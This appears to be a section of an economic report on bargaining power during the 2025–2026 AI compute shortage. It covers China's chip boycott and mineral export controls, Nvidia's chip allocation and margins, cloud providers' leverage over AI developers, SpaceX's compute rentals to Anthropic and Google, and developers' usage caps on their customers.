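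The refusal was expensive for Chinese companies. Sen reports in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that by late October 2026 a server with eight H200s sold in China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times its price a year earlier. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because AI chips became more expensive everywhere. But 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would fill 75,000 such servers, and letting them in would surely have lowered the price.

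Beijing turned down the H20 in the summer of 2025, and Washington offered the much stronger H200 in December. The boycott may not have prompted that offer, since Huang had spent months lobbying for it and Trump had just agreed a trade truce with President Xi Jinping. Beijing then held back most of the H200s as well, so it probably hadn't refused the H20 in order to get a better chip.

Beijing's stated reason for the refusal was to depend less on American technology. Like a very high tariff, the refusal guaranteed customers for Chinese chip makers. Boycotts are usually weak in a shortage because companies can break ranks, but the government could stop the chips at the border. The refusal was hardly leverage, though, since Beijing does not seem to have asked Nvidia for anything in return for orders. It was also incomplete, as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million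 of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, for over $35 billion.

### Minerals

China's position as a seller was much stronger. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chip makers use. That December it did the same for some kinds of graphite. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it required licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and disk drives. That October it announced much wider rules, which would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths.

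The United States did not soften its chip policy after China restricted mineral exports in 2023 and 2024. BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Trump administration later declined to enforce. China's December 2024 ban on mineral exports applied only to the United States, and minerals still reached American buyers through other countries, as oil had during the Arab embargoes. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico, which mine little of it, jumped within months.

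China's export licensing rules of April 2025 applied to buyers in every country, so there were few places from which the metal could be rerouted. Officials approved licences slowly, and by early June some car plants, including a Ford factory in Chicago, had stopped for lack of magnets. China's control over supply comes from refining. In Akimitsu's figures, rare earth processing scores 8,100 on the concentration index, equivalent to one country holding about 90% of the market, while the ore in the ground is less concentrated. Other countries could therefore build refineries, but that takes years.

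The concessions came soon after. In Geneva in May 2025, the United States cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China cut its own from 125% to 10%. After talks in London in June, Washington lifted fresh limits on chip-design software. In July it reopened H20 sales, which Lutnick said was part of the deal on magnets. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, Washington lowered tariffs again and suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. China suspended its October rules and its 2024 ban. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) concludes that the mineral controls helped pressure Washington into backing down.

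That seems right, although China gained less than the list suggests. The tariffs, the software limits, the H20 ban and the ownership rule were all less than a year old when Washington eased them, so most of the concessions moved China back towards its position in January 2025. The tariffs were also hurting American importers, so Trump had his own reason to cut them. Permission to sell the H200 went further, because no chip that powerful had been legal to sell to China since 2022, but this was the concession that Beijing chose not to use.

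The remote-access rule is the clearest failure of this leverage so far. Washington published it eleven days before the pause in China's mineral ban was due to end. China's Commerce Ministry promised "countermeasures" if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but a week later it extended the pause to 27 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing should hold off on new rare-earth controls, which would wreck the truce, and negotiate with the friendlier parts of the Trump administration.

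China still restricts mineral exports. Exporters need licences, and sales to American military users remain illegal, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Shipments of rare earths are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). By renewing the pause in its export ban for two months at a time, China can threaten to end it at every round of talks. Each round also gives American buyers another reason to pay for refineries elsewhere, which is the reaction Hirschman expected from the weaker partner.

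### Nexperia

The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Dutch city of Nijmegen that makes billions of cheap, simple chips, many of them for cars. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe and sends roughly 70% of its output to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which cuts the wafers into chips and packages them.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to give himself a veto over Nexperia's decisions. He feared that its Chinese management was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive a week later. On 4 October China banned exports from the company's Dongguan plant. Car makers had only weeks of stock and had to test even simple replacement chips before using them. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada.

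The European and Chinese halves of the company depended on each other, and the European half stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October. But car makers outside China felt the shortage first, and their governments wanted it to end. After the Busan meeting, China began to allow exports for civilian use. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November.

China's export ban on chips that cost a few cents each therefore got the Dutch government to change its conduct within seven weeks. The victory was partial, since the court's suspension of the chief executive stayed in force and Wingtech did not regain control. The two halves of Nexperia also kept quarrelling over wafers and payments. China had just got the American ownership rule suspended, which would have applied to Nexperia, and that may have made it easier for the Dutch to step back.

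### Do the controls hold China back?

Supporters of the controls point to how few AI chips China can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 that year. If so, the H200s stuck in Hong Kong in 2026 were three times Huawei's 2025 output. Kessler had an interest in giving a low number, and some private estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled foreign chips and memory before the rules tightened. Once those stocks run out, American limits on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines restrict what Huawei can make. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model in 2025 because training it on Huawei's chips had failed.

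The opposite argument is that the controls gave Chinese chip makers the customers they had lacked. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The revenue of Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, rose more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, but only to about $400 million, less than half a percent of Nvidia's revenue over roughly the same months. But James, writing a year later, thought the H200 had arrived too late because domestic chips were already taking over the Chinese market. Chinese developers have also kept releasing open-weight models that customers abroad use. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who predict that the new rule will not curb China's progress, a prediction one would expect in a state newspaper.

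US export controls probably have two effects, which work at different speeds. Chinese companies have less computing power now than they would have had with free access to Nvidia's chips, and in a few years Chinese chip makers will have more money and experience than if they had competed with Nvidia. South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride within months because its suppliers already knew how to make it, but China does not yet know how to make a factory-ready equivalent of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet scanners.

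Beijing has itself been shutting out Nvidia's chips since 2025, so some of the shortage and some of Cambricon's growth would have happened even under looser American rules. The import limits also suggest that Chinese companies don't yet prefer Huawei's chips, because Beijing would otherwise have no need to stop them from buying Nvidia's. Beijing's objections to the remote-access rule suggest that it still values the foreign data centres too. If BIS enforces the rule, Chinese companies will lose most of that rented compute after 17 February 2027, and Beijing will have to decide whether it can still leave 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.

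## AI developers as buyers of compute, 2023 to 2026

The backlog of orders that let Nvidia do without most of its Chinese sales began to build up in 2023. After ChatGPT's success, large technology companies sought accelerators, and most wanted Nvidia's H100, for which buyers waited many months. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so they depended on how many chips Nvidia chose to sell to their providers.

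### How Nvidia shared out its chips

Nvidia set prices for the H100 and then decided whom to serve first, rather than selling to the highest bidder. Huang told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to customers whose data centres were not ready. That rule is sensible because it keeps chips from sitting idle, but it leaves a lot to Nvidia's judgement. Later that year Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, said that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang over dinner to take more of their money, and that it had worked. Although Ellison and Musk were two of the richest people in the world, they had nothing to threaten Huang with.

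Some small cloud companies were surprisingly successful at getting chips. Nvidia invested $100 million in CoreWeave in April 2023, and CoreWeave obtained large numbers of H100s while much bigger companies were asking for more. Unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, CoreWeave was not designing its own AI chips. By supplying it, Nvidia gained a customer that was unlikely to become a competitor and became slightly less dependent on the three larger companies.

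It is less clear whether Nvidia punished buyers who considered other suppliers. Jonathan Ross, who ran the rival chip company Groq, told the Wall Street Journal in early 2024 that customers feared slower deliveries if Nvidia learned they were talking to its competitors. Ross had a commercial interest in saying so, and there is no public proof that Nvidia delayed an order for this reason, but the fear alone could keep buyers loyal. Nvidia hired Ross in December 2025 as part of a licensing deal with Groq reportedly worth $20 billion.

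### Who earned the scarcity rent

A company's gross margin is the percentage of its revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells. When a shortage raises prices faster than costs, the margin rises, so margins give a rough idea of which companies collected the extra profit from the shortage.

| Gross margin, % | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (year to the following January) | 57 | 73 | 75 | 71 |
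| TSMC | 60 | 54 | 56 | 60 |
| Micron (year to about 1 September) | 45 | −9 | 22 | 40 |

Nvidia was the first to profit from the shortage, as its gross margin rose from 57% to 73%. A chip that costs $27 to make would sell for about $63 at the old margin and $100 at the new one. If the shortage explained the whole change, buyers paid almost 60% more because of it. That estimate is probably too high, because the H100 was much better than earlier chips and most AI software ran best on Nvidia's products, so the company could have raised prices anyway. Its margin slipped in 2025, partly because of an accounting charge on its H20 chips.

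Nvidia could not have made the H100 without TSMC, yet TSMC's margin fell in 2023, when sales of phone and computer chips were weak. TSMC could probably have charged Nvidia much more. In June 2024 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, joked that he had complained to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about the price of Nvidia's products and was thinking of showing TSMC's value too. TSMC seems to have preferred customers who would still buy from it in the next slump, as it had during the car-chip shortage, and it raised its prices gradually. Its margin reached 62% in the last quarter of 2025.

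The memory makers were losing money in 2023 and benefited from higher prices only later. By the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue had risen nearly fivefold in a year while output had barely grown, so the average price was about 4.5 times its level of a year before. A maker with a 40% margin before the rise would have had costs of $60 on every $100 of sales. If those costs stayed the same, the same chips would now sell for $450 and the margin would be 87%.

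Companies that rented out Nvidia's chips earned much lower margins at first. According to documents that The Information described in October 2025, Oracle made a gross profit of about $125 million on $900 million of such rentals in one quarter, a margin of 14%. Oracle replied that it expected a margin of 30% to 40% once its data centres were running fully. By November 2026, after a year of rising rents, the research firm New Street forecast a long-term margin of 40% to 50% for SpaceX's compute business, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026).

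Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, nearly half of its $11.6 billion in revenue, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that it still made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters covered by its prospectus. Its customers were therefore paying enough to cover the scarcity rent on its compute. Because Anthropic could afford to pay even more, it was in a weak bargaining position as a buyer.

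### The memory shortage of 2026

AI caused much of the DRAM shortage indirectly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. If a maker moves 10 of its 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, those 10 wafers yield only about a third as many bits, so its total output of bits falls by almost 7% even though it processes as many wafers as before. Makers were glad to switch because AI customers paid well.

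Orders from AI developers added to the pressure. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, roughly 40% of world production at the time. OpenAI had not committed to buying anywhere near that much, but other buyers could not tell how much it would actually buy, so they had a reason to order early. Two months later Micron announced that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so that it could serve its larger customers.

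The buyers who did best had paid in advance. According to South Korean press reports, Nvidia gave SK hynix and Micron hundreds of millions of dollars each in 2023 to secure high-bandwidth memory. In 2026 it committed far more through multiyear memory deals, which made up most of the latest rise in its purchase commitments. Like the contracts that followed the car-chip shortage, these deals secured supply but kept the buyer from leaving if prices fell.

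Being TSMC's largest customer no longer protected Apple from shortages and price rises. Apple accounted for a quarter of TSMC's revenue in 2021 and had usually been first to use its newest production lines. In 2025 Nvidia reportedly overtook it, with 19% of revenue against Apple's 17%. In January 2026 the journalist Tim Culpan reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had warned Apple to expect its largest price rise in years, and that Apple now had to compete for capacity. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told investors that month that a lack of advanced chips was limiting iPhone sales. The price Apple paid for memory in its latest phones had reportedly more than doubled.

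Apple was buying as much as ever, so a drop in its orders can't explain the change. Another customer now wanted the same production lines, and its products earned more from each wafer. Apple's orders therefore had less of an advantage over the next best use of TSMC's machines. Even so, Apple overtook Nvidia as the world's most valuable company in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

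### What gave some buyers leverage

A few buyers could credibly threaten to do without Nvidia. Google has designed its own accelerators, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), since the mid-2010s, and Amazon has designed a chip called Trainium. Both chips also depend on TSMC and high-bandwidth memory, so they add little to the total supply of compute. But they give Google, Amazon and anyone who rents the chips from them an alternative to Nvidia.

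Anthropic has spread its computing across suppliers more than any other AI developer. Its commitments cover Trainium chips from Amazon, TPUs from Google and Nvidia chips from SpaceX, according to InterCapital's *meet the father of claude*. Each type of chip needs its own software work, which is expensive, but a developer that has done it can move some of its load from one supplier to another.

OpenAI may have paid less for Nvidia chips because it could have bought TPUs instead, even though it used none. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that this option had saved OpenAI about 30%, counting Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI as a discount on the chips. Nvidia had announced in September that it intended to invest up to $100 billion. SemiAnalysis argued that Nvidia preferred investing in an important customer to cutting its prices, because other buyers would demand the same cut.

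A supplier's investment in a customer is a discount only if the supplier pays more for the shares than they are worth. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, as tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reported. Part of the $15 billion was invested at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and by May investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. In hindsight Nvidia and Microsoft got a bargain, so the investment was not a discount, but it gave Anthropic money when it needed a lot of it. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was never completed, and in February 2026 it agreed to buy $30 billion of shares instead.

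Other suppliers used their own credit to help Anthropic get computing power. One company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, that company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, guaranteed $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would bear much of the loss. A supplier with many customers able to pay in cash would have had little reason to take that risk.

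### OpenAI's warrant for AMD shares

AMD, a distant second to Nvidia in accelerators, made the largest concession. On 6 October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install AMD chips with a total power demand of six gigawatts, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD gave OpenAI a *warrant*, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each.

OpenAI receives the right to the AMD shares in stages, as its purchases grow from one gigawatt to six. AMD's share price must also reach set levels, the last of which is $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial targets. AMD shares closed at about $165 on the last trading day before the announcement. The 160 million shares were worth about $26 billion at that price and would be worth $96 billion at $600.

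AMD said only that each gigawatt would bring in tens of billions of dollars. Suppose it was $25 billion, or $150 billion for all six. If *S* is AMD's share price when OpenAI sells its shares, the warrant returns this fraction of what OpenAI spends:

$$\text{rebate} = \frac{160 \text{ million} \times S}{\$150 \text{ billion}}$$

The rebate would be 18% at $165 a share and 64% at $600. OpenAI can't get all the shares at $165, so the 18% figure only shows the scale of the offer.

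AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost of the deal by owning a smaller part of the company. Adding 160 million shares to the existing 1.62 billion or so would increase the total by about 10%, so these shareholders would be better off if the deal raised the company's value by more than that. AMD's shares rose 24% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors thought the deal was worth much more than it cost.

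OpenAI had leverage over AMD although it did not control any chips. AMD lacked proof that its chips could do the largest AI jobs, and an order from the best-known developer would help persuade other buyers. Prestige, one of Emerson's remedies for the weaker party, worked here during a shortage. That is evidence against the control version of the claim, though buyers were not yet lining up for AMD's chips.

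AMD gave Meta a warrant for the same number of shares in February 2026, also for six gigawatts. AMD's later agreement with Anthropic looks less generous. According to Forkast, AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside two gigawatts of chips, so AMD receives shares instead of giving them away. One explanation is that AMD had by then won the famous customers it needed, and that buyers short of compute had become less choosy.

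### When the provider presses the developer

Most AI developers are smaller than the companies that rent them compute, and those companies have often bought shares in the developers. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

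The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained large stakes in the developers and rights to share in their revenue. In some cases they had also obtained rights to be consulted or to be the developer's exclusive provider. Developers had promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services, and some got discounted compute in return. The staff worried that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch providers, give cloud companies sensitive information about developers who compete with them, and leave other developers short of compute and engineers. The published report described what the contracts allowed and did not show that a cloud company had used its rights to harm a developer.

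Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how long a cloud provider's hold over an AI developer can last. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, then agreed in 2023 to invest about $10 billion more. Exclusivity worked against OpenAI once it wanted more compute than Microsoft could build. In January 2025, when OpenAI announced a huge data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, Microsoft gave up exclusivity for a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it new business before going elsewhere.

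OpenAI then needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise its business, and part of SoftBank's investment depended on OpenAI finishing this by the end of 2025. Microsoft agreed in October. It received a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion, and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. In return it gave up the right of first refusal. Microsoft's leverage that autumn came mainly from its power to block the reorganisation as SoftBank's deadline approached, and much less from the chips it owned.

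OpenAI's bargaining position kept improving. It signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, and in April 2026 Microsoft accepted that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft owned more than a quarter of OpenAI by then, so it would also have lost money if a lack of compute had held OpenAI back. A provider's power over a developer depends on its ability to supply compute, and during the shortage Microsoft could not supply enough to justify keeping OpenAI to itself.

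From late 2023 Anthropic had two cloud investors, Google and Amazon, and could use the competition between them to bargain. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares to the public, describes the main holders of one class of its shares as "strategic business partners", and these shares normally carry no votes. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft restrict Anthropic much more. It mostly cannot cancel them unless the provider commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, and it must pay even for capacity it doesn't use, according to Infobae. The agreement with Amazon alone commits it to at least $110 billion by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

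Anthropic's commitments came to about $900.9 billion in November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. At most $120.5 billion of that, or 13%, was for SpaceX, under agreements that either side could soon cancel. SpaceX was the big supplier that Anthropic could most plausibly threaten to leave.

### Rental prices in 2026

Rents for AI chips had been falling for two years before the shortage. The software company Cast AI found that an H100 rental cost 88% less in September 2025 than in January 2024, according to Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*. Rents bottomed out in the first quarter of 2026 and began to climb in the spring, though Cast AI had expected further sharp falls. The prices below are for short rentals on the open market and come from Silicon Data and Ornn, two companies that track it, as reported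 in *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026), finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026) and Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H100 and H200.

| Date in 2026 | Chip | Dollars per chip-hour | Tracked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | H100 | just under 2 | Silicon Data |
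| January | B200 | just under 5 | Silicon Data |
| 30 May | B200 | 6.11 | Ornn |
| 21 June | B200 | 4.22 | Ornn |
| Early August | H100 | nearly 3 | Silicon Data |
| Early August | B200 | 5.50 to 5.80 | Silicon Data |
| November | H200 | 6.53 | Ornn |

By late October, rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Ornn data in the Asianet Newsable article. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143%, 111% and 54% from the same source. The exact rises are therefore uncertain, but both sets of figures show increases. Chips normally lose value as they age, but in 2026 the rent for even the six-year-old A100 rose after January.

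The June drop shows how thin this market is. The price of the B200 fell 31% in three weeks, while some business customers were limiting their AI spending, and then recovered. Seoyoung Kim, a finance professor at Santa Clara University, told CNBC that many customers did not know how much compute they would need in a year and many providers did not know how many chips to order.

Compute providers used the rise in rents to lengthen their contracts as well as to charge more. CoreWeave raised its prices by about a fifth and asked smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one, according to press reports that spring. A three-year contract protects the provider if rents fall. The customer is betting that the shortage will last, and gives up the option to leave.

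Developers that had signed fixed-price contracts in 2024 or 2025, before prices rose, were now paying less than the market rate, as 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) points out. Their providers could raise the price when those contracts ended.

### SpaceX's rentals to its rivals

Musk's company xAI, a large owner of compute, entered 2026 with spare capacity. It had built a data centre called Colossus in Memphis to train its chatbot, Grok, but used less than half of it during 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. The first part, Colossus 1, contained several kinds of chip, which made it inefficient for training large models, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

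Anthropic was limiting how much its paying users could do because it lacked the compute to serve them, and new data centres would take years. In May it rented all of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, even though Musk had called its AI "misanthropic and evil" three months earlier. The deal soon grew to include part of the newer Colossus II, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus.

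Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings. In June the agreements covered about 325,000 chips. A month has about 730 hours, so Anthropic was paying roughly

$$\frac{\$1.25 \text{ billion}}{325{,}000 \times 730} \approx \$5.27$$

for each chip-hour, across a mixture of old and new chips. That was about the market price of a new B200 and well above the price of an H100, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have got a discount for its size. It was buying immediate delivery, which hardly anyone else could offer.

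Either SpaceX or Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice after the first few months. Musk wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", which makes sense when rents are rising. If the contract price is $5 and the market price rises to $7, SpaceX can give notice and offer the chips to another customer, so Anthropic has to pay about $7 to keep them. If the market price falls to $4, Anthropic can give notice and SpaceX has to lower its price. Because either company can cancel, the clause helps whichever one the market favours, and the rent follows the market about three months late.

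SpaceX had another reason to like the clause. US securities rules require a company to publish contracts on which its business substantially depends, and in May officials asked SpaceX why it had not filed these. SpaceX replied that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers given the shortage". It was describing a seller's outside option, though it was arguing to keep the contracts private.

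By October Anthropic had expanded its business with SpaceX and agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Infobae. Neither side could give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed "Customer B" in SpaceX's quarterly report. If Bloomberg is right, Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion.

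Google became SpaceX's second large tenant, although it owns more compute than anyone else. It pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Google could cancel or take fewer chips at a lower fee if SpaceX missed a September delivery date and still hadn't delivered after a month's grace. SpaceX's cloud contracts typically run for three years, with the same 90-day exit for either side.

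These short contracts suited SpaceX while compute stayed scarce, but they exposed it to the loss of a large customer. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) gives the company's revenue forecast for the first quarter of 2027 as $33 billion to $37 billion, and Anthropic's $9.3 billion would be at least a quarter of that. SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), but it expected to invest $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, and Hargreaves Lansdown thought it would need to raise more money within six months. SpaceX would therefore find it harder to leave a large data centre empty while it looked for a better tenant.

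### The price cuts of November

On 11 November an account on X published what it described as a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and stock-market analysts, in which Anthropic said it would not extend the SpaceX contract beyond the middle of 2027. Neither company confirmed this, according to Infobae. Musk replied that SpaceX would be glad to have the capacity back but that he expected Anthropic to keep it. A week later he told a New York Times conference that Anthropic was very likely to keep renting and wanted another 10 gigawatts.

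On 25 November, SemiAnalysis sent its clients a note that became public through press reports such as IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026). According to the note, SpaceX had cut its asking price for short rentals of small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. SemiAnalysis also wrote that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to others from early 2027 at around $5 an hour. All public reports of both claims rely on this note, and Anthropic had announced nothing.

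The cut for small customers started from a very high price. Silicon Data had the B200 at $5.50 to $5.80 in August, and even $10 is well above that. SpaceX may have been charging a premium that buyers stopped accepting. CafeF reports that New Street sees the cut as a move towards the prices that Anthropic and Google already paid, not a collapse. If so, small customers had been paying over a third more, which fits the theory that buyers who are large compared with the queue get better terms. It may also cost more to serve many small customers for a few weeks each.

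The offer on the H200s is better evidence that the market was easing. The price of $5 for delivery in early 2027 is 23% below the $6.53 that buyers were paying for the same chip in November. A seller who expected the shortage to continue would probably not have offered such a low price. SpaceX also planned to add large numbers of newer chips in 2027, which SemiAnalysis saw as a reason to find customers for the old ones quickly. CafeF reports growing supply, especially in Asia, and surplus capacity in some markets, partly because of new American limits on exporting advanced AI chips and servers to certain countries.

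The lost lease would be small compared with the rest of the relationship. 50,000 chips rented around the clock at $5 an hour each would bring in $2.2 billion a year, or about 6% of what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX annually from December. So the note and Musk's denial could both be right, since Anthropic might give up older chips and still want more of the newest ones. Only the unconfirmed summary of the analysts' meeting, in which the whole contract ends by mid-2027, directly contradicts Musk, and he had an obvious interest in denying it.

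There is no public sign that Anthropic asked for a lower price or threatened to leave to get one. But it was in a better position for the coming talks than it had been in May. It could point to $5 chips, its other suppliers had new capacity on the way, and from January it could give notice. SpaceX's claim that other customers would easily take the capacity was also about to be seriously tested for the first time.

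On 28 November, however, Musk wrote that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips but still rising, sometimes by a lot, for large clusters built to train models, and that SpaceX's average rent was going up (IT之家, *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026). He gave no rent figures. If he was right, falling rents first helped start-ups and others who rent a few hundred chips at a time, while the largest developers were still bidding against each other for the clusters they needed most.

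## Customers of AI developers during the compute shortage, 2025 to 2026

Developers passed the shortage on to their customers, mostly by limiting how much each could use. Businesses use a developer's models through an *API*, which lets one program call another, and pay by the *token*, a fragment of text. Private subscribers usually pay a monthly fee. Unlike buyers of advanced chips, both kinds of customer could choose among several sellers, so their experience shows how much that choice helps when every seller is short of compute.

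### Caps, meters and outages

Demand grew fastest for agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves and use far more tokens than a chat does. OpenAI's API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. A flat monthly fee works badly for agents because someone who runs them all day pays the same as someone who asks three questions. The changes below come from The Decoder and Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*.

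| Company | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Limited free access to its Gemini 3 model | After a surge in November 2025 |
| Windsurf (coding tool) | Replaced credits with daily and weekly quotas, and sold extra use at API prices | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Tightened limits at weekday peak hours, and for a time doubled the allowance outside them | Late March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Billed businesses for its coding tool, Codex, by the token instead of by the message, and added a $100 monthly plan | Early April 2026 |
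| GitHub (Copilot coding tool) | Set new limits, after which users had to wait or switch models | 10 April 2026 |

A cap can raise the real price while the advertised price stays the same. If the allowance on a $20 monthly subscription falls from 10 million tokens to 5 million, a customer who uses all of it pays $4 per million tokens instead of $2, while a customer who needs only one million is unaffected. Caps therefore mainly affect the heaviest users, who are also the least profitable under a flat fee.

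Customers also got a less reliable service. Claude's API was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April 2026, which means it was down for about 23 hours. Established cloud companies typically manage 99.99%, or about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period.

OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, its video generator, in April and the Sora API in September, partly to free compute for coding and business products. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, told the Wall Street Journal that she spent much of her time looking for compute and that the company was shelving projects for lack of it. Sora's users had no leverage over the decision, presumably because OpenAI expected to earn more by using the same chips elsewhere.

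### Google's limits on Meta

Meta had much more to bargain with than a Sora user. It planned to invest $115–135 billion in 2026 and was already a large customer of Google. It also relied on Google's Gemini models, which worked better than its own Llama models for removing harmful content and scams, according to The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026). In September 2025 the two companies, which compete for advertisers, were reportedly in talks to use Gemini to improve Meta's advertising, according to Mint's *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models*.

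In March 2026 Meta postponed its next model, code-named Avocado, because it did worse than competitors' models. Parameter, a minor news site relaying the New York Times and Reuters, reported that Meta was considering Gemini as a stopgap. Around the same time, Google told Meta that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy. The Financial Times reported this on 28 June, and *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* in The Straits Times carries Reuters' summary of that report. The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects.

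Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved work to Muse Spark, a newer model of its own. The limits were still in place at the end of June, according to the Financial Times report quoted by Nusca (2026), in *Google*. Nobody has reported that Meta threatened Google or got more capacity by complaining. Meta's two responses, needing less and finding another source, are both on Emerson's list of what a weaker party can do. Few other customers could have built their own alternative.

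The story depends on the Financial Times's unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and both companies declined to comment. Google's public statements support the claim of a shortage. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, told staff that the company had to double its capacity to serve AI products every six months. At that rate capacity would grow about a thousandfold in five years. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand, and the backlog of cloud orders had nearly doubled in a quarter. Google was also about to rent chips from SpaceX.

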